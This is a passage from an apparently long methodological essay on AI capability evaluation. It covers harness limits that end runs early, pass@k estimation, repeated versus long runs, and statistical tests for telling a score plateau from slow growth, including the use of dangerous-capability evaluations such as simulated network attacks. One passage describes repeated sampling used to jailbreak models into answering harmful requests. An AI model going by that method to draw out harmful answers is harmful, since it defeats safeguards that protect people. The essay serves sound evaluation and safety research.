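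A rule that the team calls a repetition guard ended the runs. After each submission, the harness checks whether the model has submitted at least three times in a row without using another tool. If it has, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checks whether the answers mean the same thing. If they do, the harness ends the run. On FrontierMath, submissions count toward the three even when the model has done calculations between them.

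A run that ends this way may have reached the limit of the model's ability, depending partly on the feedback. Without feedback, the model may be right to repeat an answer, because the answer may be correct. But if the harness has marked each answer wrong and prompted the model to try something different, a model that gives the same answer three times is probably stuck, and more tokens in the same session would probably help little.

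A model that gets stuck in one session may still be able to do the task, since a fresh run might begin with another idea and succeed. The guard can also make mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may judge some subjects more strictly than others, and it could treat two long answers as equivalent when they differ in an important detail. On FrontierMath, the rule could end a run in which the model had tested its answer with a new calculation each time and was about to find the error.

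An evaluator can measure the guard's effect by switching it off for a sample of the unsolved runs and letting them continue. If none of 50 such runs succeeds, the share that would have succeeded is probably below about 6%, and the guard has saved money while preventing few successes. If several succeed, the guard is causing part of the plateau. McFadyen and colleagues already have some runs of this kind, because in a minority of cases they applied the guard only after the run had finished. Those records continue past the point where the guard would have stopped them.

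### Reasoning that gets worse as it lengthens

Longer reasoning sometimes lowers the score. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema and colleagues, as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance. Shojaee and colleagues saw the effect within single answers when they extracted the solutions Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered while reasoning about the Tower of Hanoi. With one to four disks, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later solutions were slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct.

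A benchmark's curve can look flat because losses on some tasks cancel gains on others. Suppose a larger reasoning budget lets a model solve six more hard tasks but leads it to abandon the right answer on six easy ones. The total score stays the same, so the curve looks flat even though the model can now solve six tasks that it could not before.

Comparing the results task by task reveals these changes. Verma's count of how many answers improved and how many got worse is a good format because it distinguishes large gains and losses that cancel out from no change at all. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should count a task as solved if the model solves it reliably at any budget, not only the largest. Reliability matters because testing at six budgets also gives the model six chances to succeed by luck.

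### Working through a flat curve

In an invented example, a model makes 200 runs, five on each of 40 tasks, with a cap of 100 million total tokens. It succeeds in 80 runs, and its score is 40% at both 10 million and 100 million tokens. The evaluator starts to investigate why the score is flat by counting how many of the 120 failed runs ended in each way.

| Reason for ending | Failed runs | Total tokens at the end |
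|---|---|---|
| Context window full | 54 | 9.8 to 10.3 million |
| Model submitted an answer and stopped | 38 | 0.4 to 7 million |
| Three equivalent answers | 14 | 1 to 6 million |
| Machine or harness error | 14 | 0.2 to 9 million |

No run got far beyond 10 million tokens, so the flat stretch from there to 100 million provides no evidence about whether the score has stopped rising. The narrow range in the top row is typical of a limit in the harness. Because a harness can record the wrong reason for stopping, or none, the evaluator should also plot the failed runs by turns, time, cost and longest input. Many runs ending at the same value suggest a limit, even if the log doesn't record one.

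The next step is to raise the limits one at a time, starting with the one that ended the most runs. The evaluator adds compaction and resumes the 54 runs from where they stopped. Twelve now succeed, which raises the score to 46%. Of the other 42 runs, 25 end after exactly 500 turns, at about 35 million tokens. The harness had a turn limit that nobody had noticed, because no earlier run had come close to it. After the evaluator raises that limit, three of the 25 runs succeed and the other 22 continue to the cap. The score is now 47.5%, and the part of the curve near 100 million tokens is now based on runs that used that many.

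Resuming the runs is better than starting them again, because a new run gives the model another chance and some would succeed even if compaction made no difference. If the harness cannot resume a run, the evaluator should repeat the same tasks in both the old and new setups and compare the results. After testing each limit separately, raising all of them together is also worthwhile, because two of them may have been ending runs at about the same point.

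The evaluator should also test the harness with a long task that the model should certainly be able to finish. For example, the evaluator could create 300 files, each of which names the next file to open, and ask for the word in the last one. This takes at least 300 turns. At 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 600,000 tokens, three times what a 200,000-token window can hold. If the model fails, the harness is probably at fault, since the task requires almost no skill. A harder check is a task that another model has solved only after tens of millions of tokens. That model's success also shows that the task has a solution.

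Finally, someone has to read the transcripts. If a model shortened its answer to save space, the log would record a wrong answer, and the reason would appear only in the transcript. The same is true if the model refused, misunderstood the instructions or spent 200 turns trying to install a missing program. Ten transcripts, chosen at random from each way a run can end, are a reasonable start. If a fault affects a third of those runs, the chance that none of the ten shows it is about 2%. If it affects one run in ten, the chance is 35%, so the tasks that matter most for the claim deserve a closer reading.

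## Repeated attempts as a budget

A run that makes a mistake early may never recover, however many tokens it has left, so an evaluator can also use the inference budget for several independent attempts at the same task. The usual score is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

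$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 20% of them has a pass@5 of 67% and a pass@10 of 89%. Separate runs from the same starting point are independent, but successive answers within one run are not, because earlier answers can influence later ones. A run with 50 submissions therefore counts as one attempt.

In practice nobody knows $p$. The evaluator makes $n$ runs, counts the $c$ successes and calculates

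$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The estimate of pass@$k$ is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that include at least one success. Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five. If two of the ten runs succeeded, 56 of those groups include no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@$k$ on average.

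For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates pass@k for each task and then averages the results. Averaging the success rates first overestimates pass@k, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at one task and 10% at another. The average rate of 50% would give a pass@10 of 99.9%. The correct figure is 83%, because all ten attempts at the second task fail about a third of the time.

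In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers FrontierMath's 48 hardest problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight across both runs, so pass@1 was 13% and pass@2 was 17%.

The estimator works only up to $k = n$, since ten runs contain no group of 20. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that adding more tasks does not remove this limit. If a model solves a task with probability $p = 0.001$ per attempt, 16 attempts will all fail 98% of the time, just as they always would on an impossible task, yet 1,000 attempts would probably include a success. An evaluator with 16 attempts per task can therefore hardly tell a benchmark full of such tasks from one full of impossible tasks.

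### What a series of failures rules out

If a model solves a task with probability $p = 0.001$ on each attempt, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. An evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The $3/n$ limit used earlier for the cost per success comes from the same calculation in reverse. If all $n$ attempts fail, the highest $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$.

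| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of a success in ten further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The studies above commonly run each task five times. A model that fails all five runs could still succeed almost half the time. To show that an attacker with ten attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the evaluator would need about 580 failures in a row.

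Few evaluators have gone that far, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports one such test. After 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI drew ten unsolved problems at random and made 100 more attempts at each. All 1,000 failed. The 100 new failures on each problem put its success rate below about 3%, and the average rate across the ten is probably below 0.3%.

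That is strong evidence that the ten problems were very hard for GPT-5, but it does not show that they were impossible. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it in about one attempt in 1,000 and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach, but 132 attempts would include a correct solution only 12% of the time. The ten problems came from those that no model had ever solved, so the test provides little evidence about the 31 problems that GPT-5 had missed but other models had solved.

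The bound applies only to the setup that produced the failures. If every attempt uses the same misleading prompt or lacks the same tool, thousands of attempts can fail for that reason alone. In Epoch AI's collection of runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably because it alone could search the web. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved, despite being run 32 times.

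### Why a benchmark's score keeps rising

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown et al., 2024) did much to raise interest in repeated attempts as a way to use compute. It sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from small and medium-sized open models and measured coverage (pass@k), the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

Some models that almost always failed on one attempt did much better when given thousands. The tiny Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH competition problems, and Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the CodeContests programming problems. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, rose from 15.9% to 56% on software tasks with 250 attempts, when the best published single-attempt result was 43%. But repetition does not always help within an affordable budget, and the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

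Brown and colleagues found that in many cases coverage grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This slow improvement across the benchmark is puzzling, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially. If $p = 0.01$, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

The explanation is that tasks differ enormously in $p$. In this invented benchmark, a quarter of the tasks falls into each group:

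| Attempts | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to solved within about two tenfold increases in attempts. By then the next group's solve rate has begun to rise, so from 10 attempts onwards the benchmark score rises by 23 to 25 points with each tenfold increase.

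The straight line depends on an even supply of harder tasks. Suppose the benchmark has only three equal groups of tasks, with success rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.00001 per attempt. Its score rises from 67% after 1,000 attempts to 70% after 10,000, which looks like a plateau, but it reaches 88% after 100,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation against data. They used the Pythia results on 128 MATH problems and a separate set of attempts to make several models answer 159 harmful requests (jailbreaking). On individual problems and requests, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over the whole set usually followed a power law,

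$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Once most tasks are solved, the left side is roughly the share still unsolved. With $b = 0.3$, each tenfold increase in attempts would halve that share.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of tasks near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The long rise therefore depends on a small share of tasks with tiny success rates. The jailbreaking curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception that fits the theory. It rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of requests with tiny success rates.

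Correlated attempts can also cause slow growth. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that they can produce a similar curve even without a spread of difficulty, because later attempts add less if they mostly repeat earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues observed that the failure rate on individual tasks declined exponentially, which favours the spread of difficulty as the explanation, at least for their data.

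Later work has weakened the case for treating the straight line as a law. Singh and Singh construct two sets of task difficulties that produce identical success counts with 64 attempts per task. As the number of attempts $k$ grows, the unsolved share falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ in one set and eventually falls exponentially in the other. They also reanalysed Brown and colleagues' published data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. With only 16 attempts per problem, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and over 2,600 in the worst. Researchers can narrow this range by assuming a shape for the distribution of difficulty, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does, but the accuracy of the prediction then depends on that assumption.

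A newer model on harder problems also fell short of the straight line. In Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before:

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

This slowdown was measured for GPT-5 in that harness, and the next model can start well above that level. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems on the hardest tier, while all runs of all earlier models combined had solved 13. Four of the 15 had not been solved in any earlier run.

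### Finding an answer and recognising it

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, but the user still has to identify the correct one. This is easy for a formal proof, because software can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems written in the proof language Lean. A model can make any number of attempts within its fixed budget, and the proof checker identifies any that is correct.

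Without such a checker, many correct answers are generated but not selected. Brown and colleagues compared coverage with three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. According to the abstract, majority voting and reward models level off beyond several hundred attempts, but according to the main text, they level off at around 100.

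Voting stops helping because it selects the most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%, more attempts make it more certain that the wrong answer wins. The score levels off at the share of tasks on which the right answer is the most common one. A reward model could in principle find a rare correct answer, but the one tested mostly did not.

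As with Minerva's score, the plateau comes from the selection method, so coverage is the safer measure when claiming that a model cannot do a task. But in the MATH example, someone without a checker would have found the right answer less than half as often as the model produced it.

### Imperfect checkers and lucky guesses

A checker that accepts wrong answers makes pass@k too high, and the error grows with the number of attempts. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A task that the model really solves once in 100 attempts would produce the same scores, so a single success among hundreds of failures is the result that most needs checking by hand.

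Repeated attempts can also raise a score through guessing. Ten independent random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time. FrontierMath largely avoids this because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

The rare successes in *Large Language Monkeys* mostly came from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that over 90% followed valid steps. They also found one problem whose listed answer was wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, but the weaker 8B model gave it at least three times and was marked correct. An evaluator who trusted the answer key would have concluded that the smaller model had an ability the larger one lacked.

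Software tests can accept faulty programs and reject correct ones. In the same study, 11.3% of the software tasks had tests that could give different results for the same solution, so a faulty program might pass if the model submitted it often enough. The results were similar without those tasks. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. Such tests can count a success as a failure and make the curve flatten too early.

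To measure how much weak tests matter, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled programs until one passed the original tests of two coding benchmarks, then ran that program through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests more often. This limits the accuracy a model can reach through repeated attempts. If only 70% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, no number of attempts lets the weak model match the strong one.

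When they also counted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if compute was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. This limit applies to anyone who must rely on the same weak tests. It matters less to an attacker who can see whether each attempt worked. The models date from 2024 and the tasks are short, so the figure of ten may not carry over to current agents, but there would still be a ceiling because it follows from the arithmetic.

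### One long run or ten shorter ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can give them all to one run or divide them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their existing runs. For a total budget $B$ and $k$ attempts, they gave each attempt $B/k$ tokens and counted a task as solved if any attempt found a correct answer within that limit. The table compares one run at the full cap with ten runs at a tenth of the cap each. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

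| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Difference (points) | Ten runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
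| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23 to 30 million |

On the first two benchmarks, a model answers questions without tools, and a short attempt is long enough to try an idea. On the other three, it works in a computer environment and has to build on its earlier work. Splitting a budget of 5 million tokens on FrontierMath into ten attempts would have lowered the score, because many of the problems need more than half a million tokens.

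The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably somewhat too large. McFadyen and colleagues got ten runs per task by combining the five with oracle feedback and the five without. They justify this by noting that a model's first answer comes before any feedback, but they also give credit for later answers. Feedback helped a great deal on this benchmark, and a group of ten always includes the five runs with feedback, whereas a single run has feedback only half the time. Grading errors cannot explain the gain. When checked against two stronger models, the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, which would add at most about half a point over ten attempts.

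HealthBench is the clearest example of a score that rises with more runs but barely rises with more tokens per run. A 625-fold larger token budget barely changed the score within a run, but ten separate runs did much better than one. Models tended to repeat themselves within a run, while a new run could begin with a different answer.

However, the two results use different measures. The flat curve averages partial scores, while the comparison of one and ten runs uses a pass mark. That mark appears to be 0.38, the median of each run's best score, which explains why almost exactly half of single runs pass. Ten runs can therefore raise the pass rate considerably by improving the answer only a little.

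Noisy grading adds to the gain because pass@10 counts only the best of ten grades. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because it scores too high about as often as too low, but such errors cancel out in an average, not in pass@10. Some of the rise is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short runs. At the budget cap on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. The trend is tentative because it rests on six models and, for FrontierMath, only 12 problems. It fits the earlier finding that newer models make better use of long runs, and it suggests that many short runs are a poor substitute for one long run when the model is new.

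More attempts at full length avoid this trade-off but cost more. They can also raise a strong model's score. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting together solved 38% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, the same share as one run of GPT-5.4 Pro.

An inability claim depends first on the length of each attempt, and only then on the number of attempts. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A hundred attempts capped at 1 million tokens would presumably all have failed, and the $3/n$ rule would have put the success rate below 3%. That bound would have been correct for runs of 1 million tokens but would have given no evidence about longer ones. With a billion tokens, an evaluator could make ten runs of 100 million or twenty of 50 million. If all of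 them failed, the success rate could still be as high as 26% with ten runs and 14% with twenty, but the lower figure would apply only to runs half as long.

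## Telling a plateau from slow growth

Even with a sound harness and long runs, the score is often still rising slightly at the budget cap. The evaluator then has to decide whether the score has plateaued or would keep rising slowly with a larger budget.

### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

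Here $y$ is the score in percentage points. Dividing the gain over one doubling by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase in budget. If a score rises from 40% at 5 million tokens to 41.5% at 10 million, the slope is about 5 points per tenfold increase.

They call growth weak when the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in inference budget, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. They offer this cutoff as a descriptive convention, not a statistical test. The table shows which models still had a slope above the cutoff at the budget cap.

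| Benchmark | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|
| TerminalBench | All six |
| AISI cyber tasks | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Three of five |
| FrontierMath | Most of the later models, but not the two oldest |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 without feedback; Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 with feedback |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in both conditions; Opus 4.5 only without feedback; Opus 4.6 only with feedback |
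| HealthBench | None |

Only the oldest and newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, levelled off on The Last Ones, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Their slopes look alike, so an evaluator also needs the score at which each curve levelled off.

### Small gains over short intervals

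A small gain can mean a steep slope if the budget rose only a little. Dividing the study's average gains by the number of tenfold increases in budget makes them comparable. The results are average slopes between the usual budget and the cap, so the slope at the cap can differ.

| Benchmark | Budget range (tokens) | Tenfold increases | Gain (points) | Average slope (points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
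| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 1.00 | 11.67 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million | 0.14 | 1.26 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 1.89 | 11.87 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 2.80 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose by about a tenth as many points as scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but their average slope was steeper. If that slope continued, raising the cap from 10 to 100 million tokens would add about nine points, or roughly eight of the 86 tasks. Nobody has tested this, but the small gain so far doesn't rule it out.

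On Humanity's Last Exam, most models could have levelled off before the cap despite the average slope of 6, since they could have made most of their gains early. HealthBench scores are flat by either measure. Even if the whole average gain of 0.32 points had come in the last doubling of the budget, the slope would have been only about 1.

Judging a plateau by eye is less reliable because how flat a curve looks depends on how the budget axis is scaled. In *INTEGRALBENCH*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 317 definite integrals and plotted accuracy against the share of a token range that each model had used. They report that Kimi-K1.5 peaked at around 20% of the range, while DeepSeek-R1 was still improving slightly beyond 80%. But going from 20% to 100% of a range is only a fivefold increase in budget, and going from 80% to 100% is only a 25% increase. The token limit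 also cut off some answers, which counted as failures, so part of the flattening may come from the limit.

### How few runs decide the result

With 100 tasks and five runs each, a model makes 500 runs, so the threshold of 0.3 points equals about 1.5 runs. One extra success in the last doubling of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, which counts as weak growth, but a second raises the slope to 1.3, which no longer counts as weak.

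This could explain the irregular results on SWE-Bench Pro. The average gain from 16 to 30 million tokens was 0.27 points, or about 1.4 runs in 500, so one lucky run could move a model across the threshold. There is therefore little reason to look for a deeper explanation of why Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it.

Smaller benchmarks are even more sensitive to a single run:

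| Benchmark | Runs per model in one feedback condition | Slope from one late success |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 0.7 |
| TerminalBench | 430 | 0.8 |
| AISI cyber tasks | 355 | 0.9 |
| FrontierMath | 60 | 5.5 |
| The Last Ones | 5 | 2.1 (one extra step in one run) |

On FrontierMath, a model can fall below the threshold only if none of its 60 runs succeeds for the first time in the last doubling of the budget. Even then, the true rate of late success could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a slope of about 16. The two oldest models may well have reached a plateau, but these runs alone are not enough to show it.

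If no run succeeds during the last doubling of the budget, the $3/n$ rule requires about 1,000 independent runs to bring the upper limit on the gain from that doubling below 0.3 percentage points. With 500 runs, the gain could still be as high as 0.6 points per doubling, or about 2 points per tenfold increase in budget. AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 per run on average, so 1,000 runs at that price would cost about $10,000 per model.

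The evaluator needs more runs if the claim covers a whole class of tasks. Five runs on one task provide less information about other tasks than one run on each of five tasks, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs on 600 tasks. If the claim covers only the tasks in the benchmark, 1,000 runs spread evenly over them are enough, since runs on the same task are independent attempts at it.

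All these figures hold only if the unsolved runs were still going. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only 1.9% of runs used up the budget, or about ten of each model's 500. The slope at the cap therefore reflects far fewer than 500 attempts to use the last few million tokens.

### Resampling by task

Evaluators usually measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples tasks, which doesn't require assuming a value for the correlation. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each task drawn, and calculates the slope. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes form the interval. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, uses 5,000 resamples for its comparisons, the largest of which has 136 tasks with four runs each.

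Suppose three of the 500 runs first succeed in the last doubling, which gives a slope of 2. If the three successes are on different tasks, the interval runs from 0 to about 4.7. If they are all on one task, it runs from 0 to about 6, because some resamples include that task three times and others leave it out. Either way, the evaluator cannot claim a plateau or continued growth.

The choice of tasks can add more uncertainty to a score than random variation between runs. METR attributes much of the uncertainty in its time horizons to resampling the task set. Reducing that part of the uncertainty would require more tasks rather than more runs on the same ones.

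The bootstrap gives a misleading interval when no run succeeds late. Every resample then has a slope of 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, however few tasks there are. The earlier comparison of offensive and defensive security tasks contains such an interval for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose defensive score was the same at both budgets. In such cases the evaluator should use the $3/n$ limit, which for these 93 runs still allows a gain of about three points.

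### A longer final interval

One doubling of the budget covers little of the curve, so few runs succeed within it. Measuring the slope over the last tenfold increase instead raises the threshold from 0.3 points to 1 point, or five successes in 500 runs. If no run succeeds in that interval, 300 independent runs are enough to rule out a slope of 1 point or more per tenfold increase.

However, an average over a longer interval can miss a recent change. If the curve was steep at first and then flattened, the average will be higher than the slope at the cap, which only makes a plateau harder to establish. If the curve has begun to rise again near the cap, the average will be too low, so the evaluator should check where in the interval the successes fall.

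McFadyen and colleagues also measure slope over a much longer interval, from the budget where a model's score first exceeds 5% to the point where its curve flattens, or to the cap if it does not. This slope is useful for comparing how well models use extra tokens, but it cannot show whether a curve has flattened because it mainly covers the part where the curve was rising.

A curve's slope is also hardest to estimate at the end of the curve. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in testing whether a medical study followed patients for long enough. A standard estimator of the event rate is unreliable at the end of the data, so one version of their method measures the rate slightly earlier.

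### Testing for flatness

A slope that does not differ significantly from zero does not establish a plateau, because the study may be too small to detect growth. Evaluators who treat a nonsignificant slope as a plateau are therefore more likely to report one when they use fewer tasks. With 12 tasks, almost any slope will fail to reach significance.

In an equivalence test, the evaluator starts by assuming that the slope is at least as large as some margin, and claims a plateau only if the upper confidence limit on the slope is below that margin. A one-sided limit is enough when the curve cannot fall.

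Yuen and Musta argue that when medical researchers are unsure whether they followed patients for long enough, it is safer to assume they did not and require strong evidence to the contrary. Wrongly assuming that follow-up was long enough is the worse error because it leads to false conclusions about how many patients are cured. Mistaking slow growth for a plateau carries a similar risk when the claim is that a model cannot do something dangerous.

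The table shows how many independent runs an evaluator needs for the 95% upper limit to be about 1 point per tenfold increase.

| Late successes observed | Runs needed, last doubling | Runs needed, last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 470 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 630 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 1,050 |

These numbers are for one particular result, and the evaluator does not know in advance how many late successes there will be. If the true slope is 0.5 points per tenfold increase in budget, having an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1 takes roughly 6,500 runs when the slope is measured over the last doubling of the budget, or 1,900 over the last tenfold increase. Few evaluations are that large. A looser margin, such as 3 points per tenfold increase, would need far fewer runs but would support a weaker claim.

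The margin should come from the claim. Suppose the evaluator wants to say that budgets up to $B^{*}$ would add no more than $m$ points. If the curve does not become steeper after the cap, the slope must be below

$$\frac{m}{\log_{10}(B^{*}/\text{cap})}.$$

If the cap is 10 million tokens and the claim covers budgets up to 1 billion, the claim extends two tenfold increases beyond the cap. An evaluator who can accept missing a 2-point gain over that range would set the margin at 1 point per tenfold increase, while one who can accept missing only half a point would need a margin of 0.25.

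Yuen and Musta similarly treat follow-up as practically sufficient if the chance of an event after it ends is below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 1%. They assume that events do not become more frequent towards the end. That assumption is less safe for AI benchmarks, where scores can flatten and then rise again if there is a gap in difficulty between the easier and the hardest tasks.

The evaluator must choose the margin before seeing the results, because it is easy to pick one afterwards that the curve happens to satisfy. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* took a comparable precaution with its settings. It adopted each change before looking at any main result the change could affect, and discarded eight runs that had already started under the old settings without examining them.

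### Runs that ended before the cap

The calculations so far treat every failed run as if it had used the whole budget. Survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, can handle runs that ended at different points. Here the event is the first correct answer, and time is measured in tokens. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses this approach to predict an upper limit on the number of interactions an agent will need. If the budget ends before the predicted limit, nobody can check the prediction.

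The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Whenever some runs succeed, it compares them with the runs still going at that point:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the number of runs that succeed at budget $t_j$, $n_j$ is the number still going just before $t_j$, and $\hat{S}(t)$ is the estimated share of runs that have not succeeded by budget $t$. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed within 1 million tokens, machine faults end another 40 at 5 million, and 10 of the remaining 40 succeed at 20 million. Counting the faults as failures gives a score of 30%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that have not succeeded is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$, which gives a score of 40%.

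This correction assumes that the interrupted runs would have done as well as the others. That is reasonable when a random machine fault interrupted the run, but not when the model ended it by submitting a wrong answer. Suppose 50 of 100 runs end early with a wrong answer, and 10 of the other 50 succeed later. The model succeeded in 10% of its runs, but treating the wrong answers as interruptions would double the estimate to 20%.

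*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) avoids this error with a competing-risks model, which estimates the rates of correct and incorrect completion separately and treats only responses that reach the token limit as censored. The paper tests ten model configurations on competition mathematics problems. On one problem, Qwen3-8B answered correctly after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, answered incorrectly after 3,032 in another, and was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token limit in a third.

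The method gives the probability of each outcome at every budget up to the limit. These probabilities help an evaluator see whether a curve is flat because the unfinished runs are making no progress or because most runs have ended in wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues also warn against relying only on accuracy among completed responses, since that group changes as the budget grows.

Neither method shows what a stopped run would have done if the harness had told the model to continue. An evaluator can analyze the results twice, counting the runs that ended in repeated answers first as failures and then as censored, and report both analyses. If they lead to different conclusions, the only way to resolve the difference is to resume some of those runs.

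### "Never" and "not yet"

Doctors face a closely related problem when they want to know whether a treatment has cured some of their patients. A patient who has not relapsed by the end of a study may be cured or may relapse later. A cure model divides patients into these two groups:

$$S(t) = (1-p) + p\,S_u(t).$$

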